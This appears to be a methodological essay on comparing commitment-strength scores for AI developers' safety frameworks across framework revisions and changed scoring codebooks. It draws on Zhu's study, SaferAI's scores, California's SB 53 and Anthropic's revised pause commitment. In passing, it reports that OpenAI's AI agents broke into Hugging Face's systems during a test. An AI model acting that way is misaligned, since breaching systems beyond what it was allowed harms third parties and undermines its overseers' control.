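# Comparing commitment-strength scores over time when AI safety frameworks and scoring codebooks are revised

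## AI safety frameworks, their versions and the scores given to them

An AI safety framework is a public document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will judge whether a model has become dangerous, and what it will do if so. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where a group of developers agreed to publish such documents. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, indexes them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve developers with a framework and six signatories of the Seoul agreement without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

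The commitments in AI safety frameworks began as voluntary, and two jurisdictions have since given them legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the AI Office.

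A commitment-strength score is a number or grade for how firmly an AI safety framework binds the company that wrote it. Several groups now produce such scores or something close to them. The scores are hard to compare across years because developers keep revising their frameworks and researchers keep revising their scoring rules.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have four parts. Thresholds describe the abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Evaluations are tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Consequences are the steps the developer takes if it has, such as tightening security around the model, adding safeguards, delaying release or halting training. Governance covers who makes these decisions, who checks them and what the public can see.

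Conditional promises combine thresholds, evaluations and consequences. For example, in version 1.1 of its framework, Meta promised not to release a model externally if evaluations showed that it gave "significant uplift" (a real increase in someone's ability) towards a catastrophic outcome.

In *Path to Astra*, a post published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards.

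The strength of a commitment depends first on its verb. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, ranks wording in four levels. The strongest includes "must", "will" and "commit to", along with present-tense statements of practice such as "we test every model", which describe a standing rule. Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and last "recommend" and "encourage". A company that writes "will" and does nothing has broken its word, but one that writes "may" can do nothing without breaking it. Google DeepMind, for example, once wrote that a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, "will be updated through red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. It later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

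Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". A commitment can also become weaker through a change in its consequence while its verb stays the same. Meta still writes "will" in version 2 of its framework, but it now promises not to deploy a high-risk model externally unless it has strong additional evidence that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Zhu therefore treats a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope, the threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence. Zhu rejected coding the verb alone because changes of scope, actor and consequence make up most of the material changes in the texts.

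### Versions

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document". Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one version of their framework. The dates below come from Zhu's corpus.

| Developer | Name of the framework | Versions and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
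| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sep 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; from version 2, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025); 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; from December 2025, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025); 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 |
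| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025); second version (Feb 2026) |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | first version (17 Jun 2024); 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have one version each.

The same version label can refer to different texts. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with reworded ones under the same label or at the same address, without a new version number. Most of the differences are trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta's affect which models its framework covers. A copy of version 1.1 from late March 2025 drops the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework does not cover a model that only equals the most capable ones.

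OpenAI's entry is the one most likely to change. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It made the decision because of the finding that Astra might have reached the critical cyber threshold and a test in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

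No successor to version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had surfaced by 18 November 2026. On that day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including safety cases and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's practice has therefore changed, while the published framework still dates from April 2025. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, which shares its name with Microsoft's framework and is easy to mistake for a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

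Anthropic's latest confirmed version is 3.4, and a reported further update in October 2026 is unconfirmed. Anthropic did change a companion document that month. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October the company removed a goal about internal red-teaming from its list of safety goals, having completed it ahead of the target date. For the other five developers, the table includes nothing beyond Zhu's corpus, whose latest entry dates from the end of July 2026.

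### How the scorers work

A codebook is the written set of rules for turning a policy text into a score. Researchers use it to specify what counts as one unit of text, which criteria apply, what each point on the scale means, how much weight each criterion gets and which documents to read. A coder is the researcher, invited expert or language model that applies the codebook. A wave is one round of scoring, done at one time under one codebook.

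The research organisation SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, measures each framework against an ideal. The team drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion comes with a checklist. One of them requires the developer to state, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. The scale runs from 0% to 100% with seven anchor points:

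- 0%: the developer does not mention the matter
- 10%: a bare acknowledgement
- 25%: a partial treatment with sparse detail
- 50%: a moderate treatment with important gaps
- 75%: substantial detail and only minor gaps
- 90%: comprehensive detail
- 100%: the highest possible standard

The steps on the scoring scale are narrower at the ends because distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Two researchers divided the dimensions between them and gave the initial scores, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. The twelve developers and 65 criteria made 780 pairs, each with a score, quotations and a written rationale. The totals are weighted averages. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, from scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%.

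Coders in this scheme score "we may consider" lower than "we will", so the strength of the wording affects the score. But the scale mainly measures how fully a developer has addressed a subject. A developer could weaken one promise, add a detailed new process elsewhere and end with the same total. The criteria also don't test whether a process is good, so a developer that defines a threshold clearly but sets it far too high can still score well.

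The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition whose 33 indicators, in six domains, cover many aspects of company practice beyond the framework text. They list safety research and model cards (the documentation that companies release with a model) among the evidence used in broader assessments of this kind.

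That difference in coverage shows up in the results. Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in the Index, whereas SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release were more detailed, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrases. A company's conduct can also change while its framework stays the same. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Index panellists can take such a lapse into account, but SaferAI's coders cannot, because they read only the frameworks. A fall in a company's Index grade therefore doesn't prove that the company changed its written commitments.

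Zhu codes changes between consecutive published versions of a developer's framework and does not assign frameworks a level. For each pair of versions, Zhu traces every commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one and marks it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Relocated means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or a non-binding section. Commitments with no counterpart in the older version count as added. Under the codebook, a commitment that is strengthened in some respects and weakened in others counts as weakened. The corpus contains 43 versions and re-uploads, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve version pairs from the seven developers in the table. A further trace of Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 covered 61 commitments, of which 56 were retained, four were weakened and one was added.

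Zhu also checked whether someone reading the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would have learned of each material change. The study's title refers to this check. The reader would not have learned of 64% of the changes, counting those where the account only pointed vaguely to the area of change, or 30% without them.

Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu settled 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Later re-runs and second codings, also by Claude models, led to further corrections. No other person coded the texts independently, which Zhu lists as the first limitation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers studied.

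A tally of changes can show whether one company's commitments are getting stronger or weaker, but it cannot rank Anthropic against OpenAI. SaferAI's percentages can rank them, but they show change only when two scoring waves are compared, and the waves don't line up with the release of new framework versions. SaferAI's 2025 wave covers Anthropic's version 2.2, and Anthropic has published five versions since. The previous wave, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents and not just its framework. Most people who look up one developer in two such waves simply want to know whether its promises got stronger or weaker in between.

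## Separating a change in the text from a change in the measuring

Two waves of scoring can show whether a framework's commitments became firmer or weaker only if their scores are comparable. Scores are comparable if equal scores mean equally binding texts. For example, if one version of a framework scored 40 in 2024 and the next scored 40 in 2026, comparable scores would mean that the two versions bind the developer equally firmly. If higher scores also mean more binding texts, a rise from 35 to 40 means that the commitments became firmer.

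Researchers can test whether the measuring has changed by scoring the same text in both waves. The commitments in the text are the same, so its score should be too, apart from the small differences that arise whenever people code texts. If the text scores 40 in one wave and 32 in the next, the waves are not comparable. Matching scores on one text are only weak evidence that the waves are comparable, because two errors may cancel out for that text and not for others.

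If scores are comparable in this sense, we can tell only whether two texts are equally binding and, if not, which is more binding. A text that scores 40 is not necessarily twice as binding as one that scores 20, and a ten-point rise may not mean the same thing near the bottom of the scale as in the middle.

### Reliability and validity

Scores are reliable if coders who apply the same rules to the same text arrive at the same score. They are valid if they measure how firmly a text binds its developer, as intended. Reliability and validity describe a single wave of scoring, so two waves can each have both and still not be comparable. Similarly, a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer can both be consistent and accurate, but a reading of 32 means a hot day on one and the freezing point of water on the other.

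After correcting the Claude model's first pass, Zhu had the same model code all 710 commitments again three times, without access to the earlier codes. The model classified each material change by whether the developer's own account announced it, only pointed towards it or left it out. The three runs agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. This measure equals 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. But the runs agreed with the corrected codes at only 0.69 to 0.71, because the model had used the middle category, "partially announced", far more often than Zhu had. Comparing one year's figures from the corrected codes with the next year's from a re-run would therefore show a change in how openly developers report their revisions, even if the developers had behaved identically in both years.

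A mismatch like this can affect a study's conclusions. Zhu had new instances of the model blindly recode the 249 commitments on which any run differed from the corrected codes, and revised many of the codes as a result. Zhu also tested whether developers that describe a revision in prose leave out more changes than developers that list the changes item by item. Under the earlier codes, the most lenient of three statistical tests gave a 4% probability that so large a gap would arise by chance, which researchers usually accept as evidence of a real difference. Although the developers' texts had not changed, the same test gave 10% under the final codes, and Zhu reports the difference as not established.

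High agreement also does not establish validity. The coders who checked the work applied rules that Zhu had written, so they could all agree and still be wrong. Zhu treats their agreement as evidence about the procedure only. The case for validity rests on an argument that the six dimensions of a material change, such as scope and consequence, cover the ways a commitment can change in how it binds.

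Comparing commitment strength over time also requires a valid measure of it. If Stelling and colleagues measured thoroughness perfectly in two waves, equal scores would mean that the texts were equally thorough, but not that they were equally binding.

### Two ways to split one change

Let S(text, codebook) be the score that a text gets under a codebook. "Codebook" is shorthand here for everything on the measuring side, so it includes the coders and the documents they consulted as well as the written rules. When researchers publish two waves, the change that readers see is:

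published change = S(new text, new codebook) − S(old text, old codebook)

The text and the codebook have both changed between these two scores. To separate them, a researcher has to change one at a time, and that takes a score that neither wave contains. One option is to score the new text under the old codebook. The published change then splits into two steps:

- text effect = S(new text, old codebook) − S(old text, old codebook)
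- instrument effect = S(new text, new codebook) − S(new text, old codebook)

The other option is to score the old text under the new codebook, which changes the codebook before the text:

- instrument effect = S(old text, new codebook) − S(old text, old codebook)
- text effect = S(new text, new codebook) − S(old text, new codebook)

The middle score cancels when the two steps of either split are added, so both splits sum exactly to the published change. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the two splits can differ.

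| | Old codebook | New codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | 40 | 32 |
| New text | 38 | 35 |

The published score would fall from 40 in the first wave to 35 in the second, and most readers would conclude that the developer had weakened its promises. The explanation for the fall depends on which of the two splits is used.

| Order of the split | Text effect | Instrument effect | Published change |
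|---|---|---|---|
| Change the text first | 38 − 40 = −2 | 35 − 38 = −3 | −5 |
| Change the codebook first | 35 − 32 = +3 | 32 − 40 = −8 | −5 |

The revised framework scores two points lower than the original under the old codebook and three points higher under the new one. Both calculations are correct, so whether these scores show a weaker text depends on which codebook is used.

Instrument effects also appear in real data when researchers hold the text fixed. Zhu had two further Claude models code a sample of fifty commitments, using the same codebook and documents. Weakenings made up 85% of the changes to existing commitments in the sample under Zhu's codes, and 78% and 77% under the two models' codes. That difference of seven or eight points is larger than the published change in the invented example.

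### The interaction

The two text effects in the example, −2 and +3, differ by five points. So do the two instrument effects, −8 and −3. This shared gap is the interaction between text and codebook:

interaction = S(new text, new codebook) − S(old text, new codebook) − S(new text, old codebook) + S(old text, old codebook) = 35 − 32 − 38 + 40 = 5

An interaction of zero would mean that the new codebook shifts both texts' scores by the same amount. If the new text had scored 30 under the new codebook, both texts would have lost eight points when the codebook changed, and the text effect would have been −2 whichever change was counted first.

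To see where an interaction can come from, suppose the invented codebooks have only two criteria. Consequences covers what the developer promises to do when a model crosses a threshold, and disclosure covers what it promises to publish. Coders score both criteria the same way under each codebook, and only the weights change.

| Criterion | Old text | New text | Weight, old codebook | Weight, new codebook |
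|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 56 | 44 | 60% | 40% |
| Disclosure | 16 | 29 | 40% | 60% |

These figures produce the four scores above. The old text, for example, scores 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 16 = 40 under the old codebook and 0.4 × 56 + 0.6 × 16 = 32 under the new one. The developer weakened its promises to act and strengthened its promises to publish. The revision therefore lowers the score when action has more weight and raises it when publication does.

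The reversal can happen only when a revision raises the score on one criterion and lowers it on another. If the new text had scored lower on both criteria, its total would have been lower under any weights. Mixed revisions are common enough to make this a practical problem. Zhu marked 54 of 306 material changes to existing commitments as moving in both directions, and a whole framework contains dozens of commitments, so revising it creates many more chances to strengthen one part and weaken another.

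An interaction can also come from a change of scale alone. If the new codebook halved every score, the old text would go from 40 to 20 and the new text from 38 to 19. The text effect would be −2 under the old codebook and −1 under the new one, an interaction of one point. The new text would still score lower than the old one, because stretching or squeezing a scale cannot change the order of two texts. When the sign of the text effect changes, the two codebooks contain different judgements about what makes a text binding. Choosing between those judgements is a question of validity, which the four scores cannot settle.

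### When to average the two orders

A researcher who wants one number for each effect can average the two text effects and the two instrument effects. In the example, the averages are +0.5 and −5.5, which still sum to −5. Averaging keeps the result from depending on an arbitrary choice of which change to calculate first. Statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because they get different rates depending on whether they compare the two years' prices using last year's basket of goods or this year's. Some price indices combine the two rates to avoid an arbitrary choice between baskets.

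Averaging is defensible when the two text effects have the same sign and are close in size. If they were −2 and −4, a researcher could report −3 and lose little. In the invented example, the average text effect of +0.5 would mislead readers into thinking the revision barely changed the framework, when the developer cut one kind of promise by 12 points and raised another by 13. The two criterion scores are more informative than any average of the totals.

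Averaging the text effects under the two codebooks also requires that the researcher have no good reason to prefer one codebook. Suppose a team revised its codebook because the old version gave credit for promises that committed the developer to nothing. An average would keep half of that error, so the text effect under the new codebook is the better figure. A researcher who wants to know whether a conclusion published in 2024 still holds by the standard it originally used has a reason to prefer the old codebook.

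Averaging the two text effects also requires that a point mean roughly the same thing under both codebooks. If the new scale squeezes every score into half the range, an average of −2 and −1 mixes two units, like averaging a temperature change in Celsius with one in Fahrenheit. The researcher needs to convert the scores to one scale first. Even when all these conditions hold, publishing both text effects beside the average takes one extra line and lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of codebook.

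### An unchanged text whose legal force changes

The definition of comparability is harder to apply when the law around a text changes but the text does not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the California Legislature passed as *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), came into force on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework and "comply with" it. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

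The duty covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with affiliated companies, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon.

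OpenAI has not published a new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. If that document counts as OpenAI's framework under the Act, breaching it in December 2025 would only have broken a promise, but breaching it in January 2026 would have exposed the company to a fine. It is an open question whether the framework's score should have gone up when its text had not changed.

The argument that the score should change rests on the ordinary meaning of "binding". A promise binds more firmly if breaking it costs money than if breaking it causes only embarrassment. On that reading, the December text and the January text are not equally binding, so a codebook that gives both the same score fails the definition of comparability. An investor or official deciding how much to rely on a developer's promises would want the score to reflect the new penalty.

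Supporters of this view would still have to decide how large the rise should be, and it could not be the same for every commitment. The Act adds force to "we will pause", because a developer that wrote this and carries on is in breach, but it adds almost none to "we may pause", because a developer that carries on has still complied with its framework. The Act lists ten matters that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each, and the Act sets no minimum strength of wording. The penalty is also modest for the companies it covers. For a developer just above the revenue limit, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

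The opposing argument is that the score should measure only wording, because people use it to find out what the developer did. If the score also reflected the Act, a rise in January 2026 would give OpenAI credit for something the California Legislature did. Two companies with identical texts would get different scores if one had revenues of $600 million and the other $400 million, and a company's score could rise because its sales grew. The score could also fall again, with no edit to the text, if federal law overrode the Act.

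Coders would also have to make legal judgements that a framework's text cannot support. It is uncertain what counts as a violation, and not always obvious which document the Act covers. Anthropic has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu observed that the latter's rule on publishing updates follows the Act almost word for word. A coder would have to decide which of the two has legal force.

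Legal risk also predates the Act. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack that the company's AI agents had carried out on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. Its caption cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than the Act. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. If older laws can apply to a company's public statements about safety, coders cannot treat legal force before January 2026 as zero.

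The most practical objection to counting legal force is that it could hide the changes in wording that people are looking for. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to write a weaker one. If the law raised the score while softer wording lowered it, the total might not change. In Zhu's data, the share of weakenings did not rise after the Act took effect. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before that date and 72% in those completed after it, though these figures come from only twelve revisions and can't establish what the Act caused.

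Scoring the wording alone is the better rule for comparisons over time, because S(text, codebook) then depends on only two things. If legal force counted, an unchanged text under an unchanged codebook could score 40 in December and 45 in January, and neither the text effect nor the instrument effect could explain the difference. Researchers would need a third term for the law, and there would be six possible orders in which to split a published change instead of two. "Equally binding" in the definition of comparability should therefore mean that the wording of the two texts commits the developer equally firmly.

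The legal position should still be recorded beside the score, in a separate entry that gives the law, its effective date, the document it covers and whether the developer meets the law's size tests. For OpenAI's version 2, a reader would then see the same score before and after 1 January 2026, with a note that breaking the promises may have become more expensive.

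## Matching commitments when a framework is restructured

One way to score a whole framework is to rate each of its commitments and combine the ratings. To compare two versions, coders also have to work out which new commitments replaced which old ones. This is easy when a developer changes only a verb. When the developer rewrites the document, commitments may be split, merged, moved or dropped, and coders have to decide what counts as one commitment before they can score anything. Content analysts call this decision unitising. Zhu follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in treating it as the choice that most affects a study's results and is least visible in them.

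In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the central table has one column for the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and another for its recommendations to the whole industry. A footnote explains that the column of company plans only summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy, so a coder who counts every sentence will count them twice. The recommendations mostly take the form "A frontier developer should", and it is unclear whether they commit Anthropic to anything.

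A grammatical rule in Zhu's codebook settles the second question. A sentence counts as a commitment only if its subject is the developer or a named role within the developer, and it either has a verb such as "will" or "may" or describes a standing practice. Definitions, descriptions of risk, other parties' duties and reports of past tests don't count. The rule therefore excludes the industry recommendations, but it includes sentences in which Anthropic writes that it expects to keep meeting some of them. Those sentences are scored one level below sentences with "will".

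### Tracing each commitment

In Zhu's procedure for comparing two versions of a framework, the coder first lists every commitment in the earlier version and puts each into one of nine categories. Six categories cover the evidence about a model's dangers: what the developer will test for, what triggers a test or counts as crossing a threshold, how it will test, which outsiders take part, what it will publish, and what it must do in response to a result. The other three are governance, security, and safeguards that don't depend on a test result. The coder's list has 69 commitments for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and 49 for version 1.1 of Meta's.

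The coder then looks in the newer text for each commitment's counterpart, the passage that governs the same category and the same object, even if its section number or wording has changed. Microsoft, for example, once promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Both sentences concern governance and the review of the framework, so Zhu treats them as one commitment that has become weaker.

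A commitment with no counterpart counts as removed or relocated. If there is a counterpart, the coder checks whether the commitment changed materially on any of Zhu's six dimensions, such as scope or consequence. If it didn't, it counts as retained. It counts as strengthened if the threshold is lower, the scope is broader or outsiders have a larger role, and as weakened if the reverse is true. Commitments with mixed changes count as weakened, but the coder flags them.

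Zhu applies a separate rule to lists, based on legal drafting conventions. If a developer writes that it will test for dangers "including" biological weapons and cyberattacks, the list defines the scope, so dropping cyberattacks is a material change. If it writes "such as", the list only gives examples, so dropping one does not change the commitment.

Finally, the coder reads the newer text for commitments that match nothing in the older one and records them as added.

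Matching takes judgement when a developer replaces one mechanism with another. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in Effective Compute, its measure of training scale, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Neither trigger appears in version 3.0, and the first coding pass recorded the commitment as removed. On re-examination, Zhu decided that Anthropic's new promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months was a counterpart, and changed the code to weakened. The code for OpenAI's promise to enable external research and government access also changed from removed to weakened, because a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation had replaced it. Repeated checks changed 43 of the 710 outcome codes in total.

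Whether coders treat a commitment as removed or weakened doesn't affect Zhu's tally of direction, which groups the two together. It can affect a strength score, because a removed commitment scores zero while a weakened one keeps some of its credit. Two coders who interpret both texts the same way can therefore still give the new version different totals.

### Anthropic's pause commitment in three versions

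The best-known commitment in any of these frameworks is Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The wording below comes from Zhu's corpus and from version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic originally used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) to grade how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs, but since version 2.0 the term has referred only to the protections.

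| Version | What Anthropic promised | When the promise applies | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | To pause scaling, delay deployment, or both | Scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant ASL | "commit to" |
| 2.0 (2024) | To act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels | A model requires ASL-3 safeguards that the company cannot implement immediately | "will" |
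| 3.0 (2026) | To delay development and deployment as needed | The company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | "will" |

All three verbs are at the strongest level of Zhu's ranking, so the three versions would get the same score under a codebook that rates only the verb.

Under Zhu's rules, the promises in versions 1.0 and 2.0 are the same commitment because they share a category (the consequence of a result) and an object (what happens when safeguards lag behind a model's abilities). The change is material because Anthropic replaced an action, stopping, with an outcome, acceptable risk. Under version 2.0, the Chief Executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. Zhu codes the commitment as weakened. Zhu also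 codes it as silently weakened, having found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the post that accompanied version 2.0, that it maintained its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. It repeated the claim in the changelog. Zhu's code of "weakened" seems right, because an outsider can see whether a company has stopped training a model much more easily than whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's reading is still defensible, since the risk would be no higher than under a pause if interim measures gave the same assurance. The label "silent" is less apt, since Anthropic did mention the commitment and presented it as unchanged. A scorer who relied on Anthropic's account would have carried the old score forward.

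The trigger changed as well. On the LessWrong forum page *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic argued that safeguards now depended on personal judgement rather than on the results of tests specified in advance. According to the changelog, Anthropic did drop the prespecified tests. It instead required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the danger thresholds. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company cannot make that case, it will act as though the model has crossed the threshold. So Anthropic gave itself more discretion but also took on the burden of proof. Under Zhu's rule for mixed changes, that would count as weakened.

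Version 2.2 also contains a promise to pause training if a model in training becomes as capable as one that needs the ASL-3 Security Standard and the standard is not yet in place. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 do not mention adding this promise, so it probably dates from version 2.0. If so, version 2.0 split the pause commitment of version 1.0 into two clauses. Zhu's printed example matches the original commitment to the clause about interim risk. A coder who matched it to the clause about training would still record a narrower scope, because that clause covers only security and only training, but would also record that the word "pause" was kept.

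The choice affects the next match. Zhu matches the delay clause of version 3.0 to the training pause in version 2.2, not to the clause about interim risk. In Zhu's coding, the three rows of the table therefore form two pairs, each using a different sentence of the second-generation policy, rather than one continuous sequence.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in two scenarios. In the first, shown in the table, the delay lasts only until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic will delay until it matches their overall risk reduction. For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards has such a model.

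Whether this is still the same commitment depends on how much change a coder allows. Zhu codes it as the same commitment, weakened, and counts the change as announced. The PC Gamer article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* described the commitment as gone. That is also a reasonable reading, because a missing safeguard no longer triggers a halt by itself and the promise now depends on what other companies do. A coder who took this view would record one removal and at least one addition. The new clause would then be scored as a new promise containing "will", and the total would not show that it had replaced a stricter one.

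Anthropic's stated reasons for the change all concern the old promise to stop, which supports Zhu's decision to treat the delay clause as its successor. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed its thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

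Anthropic also says it decided against keeping the structure and defining the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, which were still largely undefined, so that they were easy to meet. Under that option, the pause commitment would have kept its wording while requiring much less. A coder who matched sentences would have marked it as retained, whereas the restructuring at least made the change visible.

Clause-by-clause matching can also overstate how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A coder who scores the pause clause alone gives it the top score, even though a sentence elsewhere in the same document qualifies it.

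Version 3.1 added one more sentence on the subject. Anthropic explained on its version-history page that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. The sentence contains the word "pause" but creates no obligation, so scoring by keyword search would wrongly count it as a commitment.

### The denominator

Suppose a framework contains four commitments, which a coder scores at 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The developer then deletes the two lowest-scoring ones and leaves the others unchanged.

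| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the commitments in the text | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Average over the original four, with deleted commitments at zero | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The average rises to a perfect score even though the developer now promises less, because deleting weak commitments reduces the number of commitments by a larger proportion than it reduces the sum of their scores.

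The sum gets the direction right in this case, but formatting alone can raise both the sum and the average. Suppose a framework has two commitments, scored at 1 and 0.5. If the developer rewrites the first as three bullet points, each with its own "will", the sum goes from 1.5 to 3.5 and the average from 0.75 to 0.88, even though the developer has promised nothing new. Neither measure is therefore reliable after a restructuring unless the coder has matched the units first.

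Meta's 2026 revision is the most extreme case in Zhu's data. Of the 49 commitments in version 1.1, 25 stayed the same in substance, 13 became stronger and 11 became weaker, disappeared or moved. Meta also added 57, so version 2 contains between 95 and 106 commitments, about twice as many as before.

If all 49 old commitments had survived unchanged with an average score of 0.8 (an invented figure), adding 57 new ones that averaged 0.5 would lower the framework's average to 0.64 but raise its sum from 39 to 68. If the new ones all scored 1, the average would rise to 0.91 and the sum to 96. A reader could conclude from the same revision that Meta had weakened its framework or greatly strengthened it, even though no existing commitment had changed.

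Additions also dilute the changes that matter most. Meta replaced its promise not to release a high-risk model with a promise to release it only with adequate safeguards. That was one commitment among 49, or 2% of an unweighted average, and in a framework of 106 it is less than 1%. Additions dilute counts of changes too. Of Meta's 24 material changes to existing commitments, 11 (46%) were weakenings, removals or relocations, but including additions in the denominator lowers the share to 14%. Zhu excludes additions from the 46% figure and reports them separately.

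Some apparent additions may not be new. Naver's 2024 framework is public only as a summary page, so a commitment that first appears in version 2.0 may already have existed in a fuller text. Zhu warns that the count of additions for this pair of versions is too high.

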